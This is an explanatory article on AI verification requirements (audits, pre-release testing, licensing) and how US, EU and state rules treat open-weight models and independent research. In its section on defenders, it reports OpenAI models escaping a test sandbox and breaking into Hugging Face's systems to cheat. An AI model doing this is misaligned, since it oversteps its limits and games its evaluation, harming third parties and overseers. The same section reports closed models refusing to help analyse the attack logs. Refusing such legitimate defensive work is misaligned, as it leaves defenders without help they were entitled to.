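# Verification requirements for AI, open-source research, and independent access to models

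## Open models and the kinds of verification

Verification requirements for artificial intelligence are rules under which someone other than the developer must check an AI model or the company that built it. Some apply before a model is released and can block its release. Others only require the company to publish what it has done about safety. In the United States, state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry all proposed outside assessment during 2026, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

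Such rules are hard to apply to open models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety procedures depend on the developer still being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. A developer that has published its model can do none of this. Critics of strict rules fear that fewer developers would publish their models under them, and that research that depends on published models would shrink as a result.

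### What weights are

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of words. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the program computes every answer from them and the user's input. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion parameters, which are essentially its weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 550 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running a model of that size takes expensive hardware and some expertise, but someone who has both, along with the weights, needs nothing else from the developer.

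The company that runs a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send in text and get text back, and the company decides what else they may see.

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal computation. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, and much of their work requires reading or changing the intermediate values it computes. The usual programming interface (API) to a closed model does not expose these values. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does some work of this kind itself, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists AISI's transparency team among those who need weights.

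The holder can also retrain the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a general model that learns to write like Stephen Sondheim from extra training on his lyrics. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, but on the company's servers and under its rules about data. Those rules don't apply on private hardware, where fine-tuning can make a model better at taking medical notes but can also stop it from refusing harmful requests. Another technique, distillation, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and so can pass on some of a closed model's abilities without anyone seeing its weights.

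Users can run an open model on their own machines, so a hospital can apply it to records that are not allowed to leave the building, and people without a reliable internet connection can use it. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later. On 14 September 2026, DeepSeek began sending all requests for its V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash, and planned to do so until V4.1-Pro arrived. A researcher who tested the hosted V4-Pro in August and reran the same script that October was testing a different model under the old name. But V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so a colleague with a downloaded copy can still run the original, and will be able to in ten years if suitable hardware is still available.

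A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can deter casual users by deleting a model's files. But anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, explains. A developer can also issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can make their own versions too, and Hugging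 Face already hosts thousands whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, according to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*.

A company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Checks can therefore change who gets an open model only before its release, which is why so much of the argument about verification concerns the moment before release.

### Closed, open-weight and open source

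Newspapers and companies often call every downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

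ChatGPT and Claude are closed models under the classification in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Some closed models are available only through an app, others are available through an API, and a few allow remote fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a current open-weight model. DeepSeek offers the files of a later version on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Other developers attach more conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, which Nobel and colleagues examine, excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agrees, and prohibits some uses. Releasing weights under even the most permissive licence does not make a model open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because people cannot tell from the weights alone how the developer made them. Nobel and colleagues compare this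 to working out a recipe from a finished cake.

Olmicro, a suite of five small models that the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is fully open source. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data, the training code and 1,707 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). Ai2 built the suite for laboratories with modest hardware, so the largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as V4.1-Flash.

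The extra material lets researchers study causes. If an open-weight model overuses the word "delve", outsiders can guess that this came from some variety of English in its training text, but they cannot check. With Olmo, an earlier Ai2 model that the Open Source Initiative counts as open-source AI, researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and forget them.

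Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the Initiative's definition permits secret training data, even though a neural network's training data is in effect its source code. The objection is partly fair. The definition lets a developer withhold data that it cannot legally share, but still requires a complete description of that data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. OpenUK, in its *AI Openness Report July 2026*, makes the more practical objection that the definition never won support, and prefers to measure openness component by component. The choice of definition matters in law, because an exemption for "open-source" models would cover very few developers under the Initiative's definition and a great many under the looser usage in newspapers.

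### Six things called verification

"Verification" covers at least six practices, and an objection to one of them often leaves the others untouched.

| Kind | Who checks what | When | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosures | The developer publishes its safety plans and test results; regulators and the public read them | Around release, then at intervals | Possible fines for silence or false statements; the model usually stays available |
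| Third-party audit | An outside body compares the developer's conduct with the law or with its own safety plan | Usually at intervals while the developer operates | A critical report; repairs or penalties if the law provides for them |
| Pre-release testing | The developer, a government institute or a contractor tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model | Before release | Delay, added safeguards or a narrower release, compulsory only where a rule makes it so |
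| Licensing | A public authority decides whether a model may appear or a developer may operate | Before release or operation | No lawful release |
| Identity checks on users | The provider checks who is asking for access | Before access, sometimes again during use | That person gets no access, or less; others keep theirs |
| Mathematical proof of safety | Specialists try to prove that the model stays within a stated limit; others, or a proof-checking program, go through the proof | Before release | Safety remains unproven; a rule that required proof would keep the model back |

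Disclosure is the lightest of these, and it depends heavily on the developer's honesty. California already has a disclosure law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discusses the choices the state faces in implementing it.

Audits are meant to provide the missing outside check. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens the auditors to accounting firms, which examine a company's books without running the company. But an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its safety plan without establishing whether the plan was any good. Independence is another concern. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that California passed laws in September 2026 to recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs) and keep a register of auditors. Yet when METR, a non-profit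 that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of model credits supplied by OpenAI, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

Testing examines the model itself, and a fair test of an open model has to include what other people could turn it into. Testers should therefore fine-tune it for harmful purposes and see how dangerous it gets. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Few developers test this carefully. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Government testing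 may also happen too late to affect a release. AISI planned to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 only once its weights were public, when testing could still help warn defenders but could not prevent the release.

A test result has no binding effect unless a rule attaches a consequence to it, and licensing is the strongest such rule. An authority can make any of the other five checks a condition of approval, so how hard a licence is to get depends on which ones it requires. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring government approval before frontier models go abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm about this proposal was overblown, but also reported fears that the same framework could later support real restrictions.

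Identity checks establish who is using a model. The provider of a closed model can ask who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer could in principle also check the identity of people who want to download weights, but the check would no longer limit who has them once one of those people shared a copy.

Proof is the most demanding kind of verification and the least used. A proof would cover every input within its scope, including those no tester thought of, whereas tests only sample a model's behaviour. But someone must first state in mathematical terms what the model may never do, which is hard for a rule as vague as "do not help with a weapon". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such methods, known as formal verification, have seen little use in AI products so far. An attempt at proof may fail only because the mathematics is too hard, so a failure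 does not show that the model is dangerous.

### Whom the rules affect

The requirements apply directly to developers who publish models, including companies such as DeepSeek and OpenAI and smaller institutes such as Ai2. A requirement that takes a large company a few weeks of staff time could be more than a small institute can afford.

Researchers who study published models usually have no duties under verification rules, but the rules can indirectly limit which models they can study. If a developer keeps a model closed because it considers approval too slow or uncertain, interpretability researchers can't examine that model's internals. The line between these researchers and developers is thin, since a researcher who fine-tunes a model and posts the result has also published a model.

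Even without verification rules, researchers who test closed models depend on the company. Nobel and colleagues observe that it decides who gets access, how much they get, and what they may do with it. Publishing rules barely affect these researchers, but identity checks might exclude some of them. An audit law could help them by giving outsiders a right to examine the models, although that right might go only to certified firms and not, for example, to doctoral students.

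People therefore disagree about whether strict verification would shut out open research, either by stopping publication or by pricing out everyone except large companies. They also disagree about how independent researchers can keep access to open and closed models under whatever rules governments adopt.

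## What verification rules demand and how they treat open models

As of December 2026, no US state or federal statute requires AI developers in general to get approval before releasing a model. The state laws mostly require disclosure, while the European Union also requires developers of the largest models to test them. The US executive branch has gone further without a new statute. In June it forced two Anthropic models out of public use and had OpenAI limit the launch of one of its own. It has since drawn up a review programme for new models, which it calls voluntary. The programme has not been published and does not apply to open models.

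Most of the laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. A rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Rule | Trigger | Check | Power to block | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports to the state | None | Same duties as closed models |
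| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | None | Same duties as closed models |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks; 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No prior approval; the Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal | Open-source models exempt from the documentation duties |
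| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission designates the model | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | As above | No exemption |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Closed, "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk; no clear definitions | Government review in the 30 days before release | None on paper | Excluded |
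| White House accord, September 2026 | Signature by a company (six so far) | Internal safety team, outside auditor, board review | None | No distinction in the dated commitments |

### The state laws

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and intended uses by the time they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The framework must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any.

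The law contains no exemption for open models. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. The drafters did allow for open release in one place. The framework must explain how the developer protects *unreleased* weights from theft, which leaves the developer free to publish them later. The definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can let outside researchers test a model early without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

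New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. It requires faster incident reports than California's law does and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Its legislature passed the bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with "frontier safety framework statutes", laws built around a safety plan that the developer writes for itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

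### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Article 53 ordinarily requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. If they are based outside the EU, they also do not have to appoint a representative there.

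To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require the training code or the training data itself, so many models that do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition can still qualify. DeepSeek's MIT licence appears to meet the licence condition. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence probably does not, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit the number of users. The guidelines also exclude models whose developers charge for access.

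The exemption ends when a model counts as having systemic risk. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, but an open licence alone does not exempt it from the duties. These include testing the model, partly by attacking it as a misuser would, reducing the risks found, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft. The Act leaves the testing to the developer, but a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, adds independent evaluators in most cases.

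The Commission's guidelines are fairly generous to people who modify someone else's model. They generally become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If a developer trained an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a university group fine-tuning it would have to use over 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and courts could disagree.

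The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption clearly covers a model that stays inside a laboratory. It is less clear whether it covers a model that a laboratory posts on Hugging Face under a licence allowing commercial use, because the Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market.

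On 7 May 2026, European negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, the newsletter AI Central reported. Under that agreement, the rules start in December 2027 for standalone applications, and in August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Those rules concern particular uses of AI, while the duties described here concern the underlying models. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

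It is not yet clear how much regulators will learn from the reporting duty. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

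### From a voluntary order to control over releases

Federal testing in the United States began with agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Central reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

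In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, so they can still use powers they already have under other laws.

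On 12 June, ten days after the Center's date for the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls restrict sending goods, software or technical information abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals at home. A service open to the public cannot easily exclude foreign users, which probably explains why the controls ended public access to both models. Anthropic has since released a later version of Fable to the public.

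The same tool would be much harder to use on an open model. American export rules generally do not cover software and technology already published without restrictions, so the department would have to act before a developer posted the model's weights.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned to launch the model to everyone, but said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

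Officials went through the completed framework that the order called for with companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended or were briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government reviews a covered model for 30 days before release. During that time the company stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

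Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that open models were exempt. Axios adds that the framework expressly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models "once they've been released". This promise is limited, because a government can control an open model only before its release. Before release, only the definition of a covered model protects developers, and the administration can change that definition. It may do so, since Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

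In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that followed in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

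The accord binds the companies that sign it, whereas the August framework applies to models, so a developer of open models can be subject to one but not the other. For example, the framework does not cover the open-weight models of Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, but Nvidia has promised under the accord to hire an auditor. A small institute that has not signed the accord has no obligations under either.

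### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system". It concedes that no single step created this system, but argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these decisions together have the same effect as a licence. The June export controls matter most to this argument because they showed other companies what could happen to them. The Center argues that a company that receives a "voluntary" request after that is not really free to refuse.

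The administration describes its framework as voluntary, and its order explicitly disclaims licensing. Mitchell reports two defences of keeping the framework secret: national security, and the fact that the document is still changing. National security is a better reason for hiding the tests than for hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

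The evidence favours the Center's account of what has happened in practice. OpenAI said that it restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed. ARI, which favours federal regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center's account of OpenAI's motives is weaker. The timing is consistent with OpenAI being frightened by what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI presented the limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government, and it may have had other reasons to cooperate. It is also unclear what officials would do, or could lawfully do, to a company that refused.

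The Center accepts the government having power over releases but objects to power without rules. It says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. But it argues that under a secret process, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It therefore wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It asks for these protections for open-weight models too, which suggests it does not expect those models to stay exempt.

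For now, the framework applies only to closed models. A company can publish the weights of a very capable model without the month of government review that an equally capable closed model would face. This matters less while the best open models still trail the best closed ones. If an open model caught up, the framework would exempt its release, even though publishing weights is the hardest kind of release to undo.

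### The bills in Congress

Congress has drafted AI bills quickly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and in July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic also circulated its own proposal, which leaked in October.

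*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three bills as serious. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Rep. Lori Trahan |
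| Latest step | Introduction announced on 3 December | Discussion draft released on 2 December | New summary released on 19 November |
| Who assesses models | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
| What a developer must satisfy | A regulator's approval before release | Safety standards set by government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

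The MONITOR Act is a full licensing law, because no one could release a covered model without approval. Hashim and colleagues regard it as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The difference is that a statute would give the power a public legal basis.

SAFE AI would regulate more of what developers do internally. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer could use it, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. SAFE AI is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. Its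 Republican sponsor, Maloy, said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Older accounts of the "FRONTIER Act" can mislead because they describe the July version, which would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

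The effect on open developers depends largely on how each bill defines a covered model and a release. Under a rule like MONITOR's, publishing weights would presumably need approval just as launching a chatbot would, unless the bill made an exception. A regulator would also have reason to be more cautious with an open model, since withdrawing approval later would not help. Under SAFE AI, a covered open developer would have to deal with the government's evaluators well before publication, when it first used the model internally.

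Derivative models, which people make by modifying an existing model, are harder to write rules for, as the July FRONTIER Act shows. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a university group fine-tunes it with a millionth of that amount. The group's version is also over the threshold, because the count includes the original run. Whether the group would count as having trained a frontier model is uncertain, and would depend partly on the meaning of "substantial", which the bill left to a regulation due within 180 days. California's law counts computation similarly and so raises a similar question, while the Commission's one-third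 rule would clearly not cover the group.

If the July definition did cover the group, it would have lighter duties than a large company. It would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. The yearly audit applied only to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Continuous assessment by an IVO applied only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Still, the penalty for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, which might well persuade a university's lawyers that posting the model was not worth the risk.

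The July summary doesn't mention open weights or research, but part of its definition of catastrophic risk could help open developers. When the risk is that a model helps someone build a weapon, the definition covers only assistance "not otherwise publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds nothing to what people can already get from models online. This is a version of the marginal-risk argument, in which a release is judged by how much danger it adds to what already exists. The argument would get easier to make each time someone else published a capable model.

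The July bill also responded in detail to the complaint about secret power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. If this had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Mythos and Fable on those grounds, though it might have cited others.

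None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. If SAFE AI passed then, its emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after passage, in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

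## The case that openness should not need permission

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft organised the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is the most prominent recent statement of the case against gating, meaning any rule that makes developers pass a check or get permission before they publish weights. The letter does not mention China, although it came eight days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

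The signatories concede the main objection, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models have their own dangers, which prohibiting open models would make worse.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out, and the model developers among them all published weights already.

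OpenAI signed within about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined 24 July, lists 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the total at 235 by 2 August, and a later list has about 270 names, not including Anthropic. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

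The totals count some interests twice. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Huxiu, notes that one signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group set up by two others, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默* (Forlini and Lü, 2026) describes what several of the companies stand to gain.

| Company | Signed? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
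| Nvidia | At launch | Sells the chips that run open models; plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing such models |
| Microsoft | At launch | Sells cloud computing to people who run open models; also a major shareholder in OpenAI |
| Meta | At launch | Free models weaken rivals that charge for access |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | At launch | Invest in start-ups that cannot afford to train large models themselves |
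| Replit | At launch | Builds products on other companies' models and pays less when those models compete |
| OpenAI, Google | Within three days of launch | Sell access to closed models, which cheap open models undercut |
| Anthropic | No | Sells access to closed models; the White House accuses Moonshot of copying its Fable model to build Kimi K3 |

OpenAI was the surprising signatory, because earlier that week Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter does not require signatories to publish anything. Forlini suggests that the company may also have feared that officials would decide which models it could offer, after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Amazon also signed, although it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to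 State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

### Scrutiny by outsiders

The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas anyone can examine an open one. They compare this with open-source software, where strangers read the code and report flaws that its authors missed. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that trust should rest on evidence that independent researchers can examine rather than on a developer's assurances.

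In an older case, Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into glamorous illustrations, produced sexualised images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, an image model whose training data was public and searchable, so a reporter could find specific training images that encouraged the behaviour. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a brief by the open research group EleutherAI and five other organisations, cites the case as evidence for openness. But the reporter needed the training data, and most open-weight models are released without it.

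Huxiu's commentary points to the same weakness in the software comparison. Nobody can read billions of numbers line by line, as a programmer reads source code, so the signatories have in effect argued that open models are *testable*. Testability is still useful, because outsiders can run experiments on weights that no public API allows and publish what they find without the developer's consent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

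### Equal tools for defenders

The letter also says that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Its supporters had a recent example from July, when OpenAI models taking a security test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems in an attempt to cheat. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused because the material looked dangerous. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* (2026).

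This is good evidence that defenders can need a model that won't refuse their requests, but weaker evidence that the model must be open to everyone. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models, and a similar scheme could have given Hugging Face a closed model with fewer restrictions. But a victim needs help within hours, and a vetting scheme helps only those who have already joined.

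Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a longer historical comparison, to programs called fuzzers, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and for years they have found vulnerabilities faster than any human. They are free to download, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

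The comparison assumes that defenders can act on what they find. A software company can often patch a flaw quickly, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Amodei doubts that the assumption holds for biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. So the assumption is most convincing for well-staffed companies defending software, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every danger.

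### Single points of failure

If most of the economy depends on a few closed models, the failure of one affects everyone who uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan warned in 2023 that when thousands of apps run on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them, and an applicant rejected by one company's hiring software may be rejected everywhere.

Political decisions can also cut off access to closed models. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The British government has since begun to assess how losing access to American models would affect the country. Officials could not have switched off an open model this way, because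 its users would have had their own copies.

Anthropic itself said in June that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, so restricting its own would achieve little. The Next Web accuses the company of inconsistency for not extending this argument to open weights, but acknowledges that Anthropic could reply that it wanted to keep selling a model it could still monitor and withdraw, which is different from publishing one.

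Openness does not eliminate every single point of failure, however. If thousands of companies build on the same open-weight model, they share its weaknesses just as customers of a closed model do, and some will never install a corrected version. Having several good models to choose from protects against this. Open weights make that easier, since companies can adapt existing models instead of training their own.

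### Licensing and regulatory capture

Kapoor and Narayanan made the academic case against licences in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Their argument about feasibility has four steps:

1. People who mean harm will ignore a licensing rule, so the government has to find unlicensed training runs for itself.
2. It could do so by making data centres report customers who use large amounts of computation.
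3. The computation needed for any given capability keeps getting cheaper, so the government would have to watch ever smaller customers, in every country.
4. Limiting the rule to the largest models makes it easier to enforce, but only "a few years" pass before many others can afford to build a model that good.

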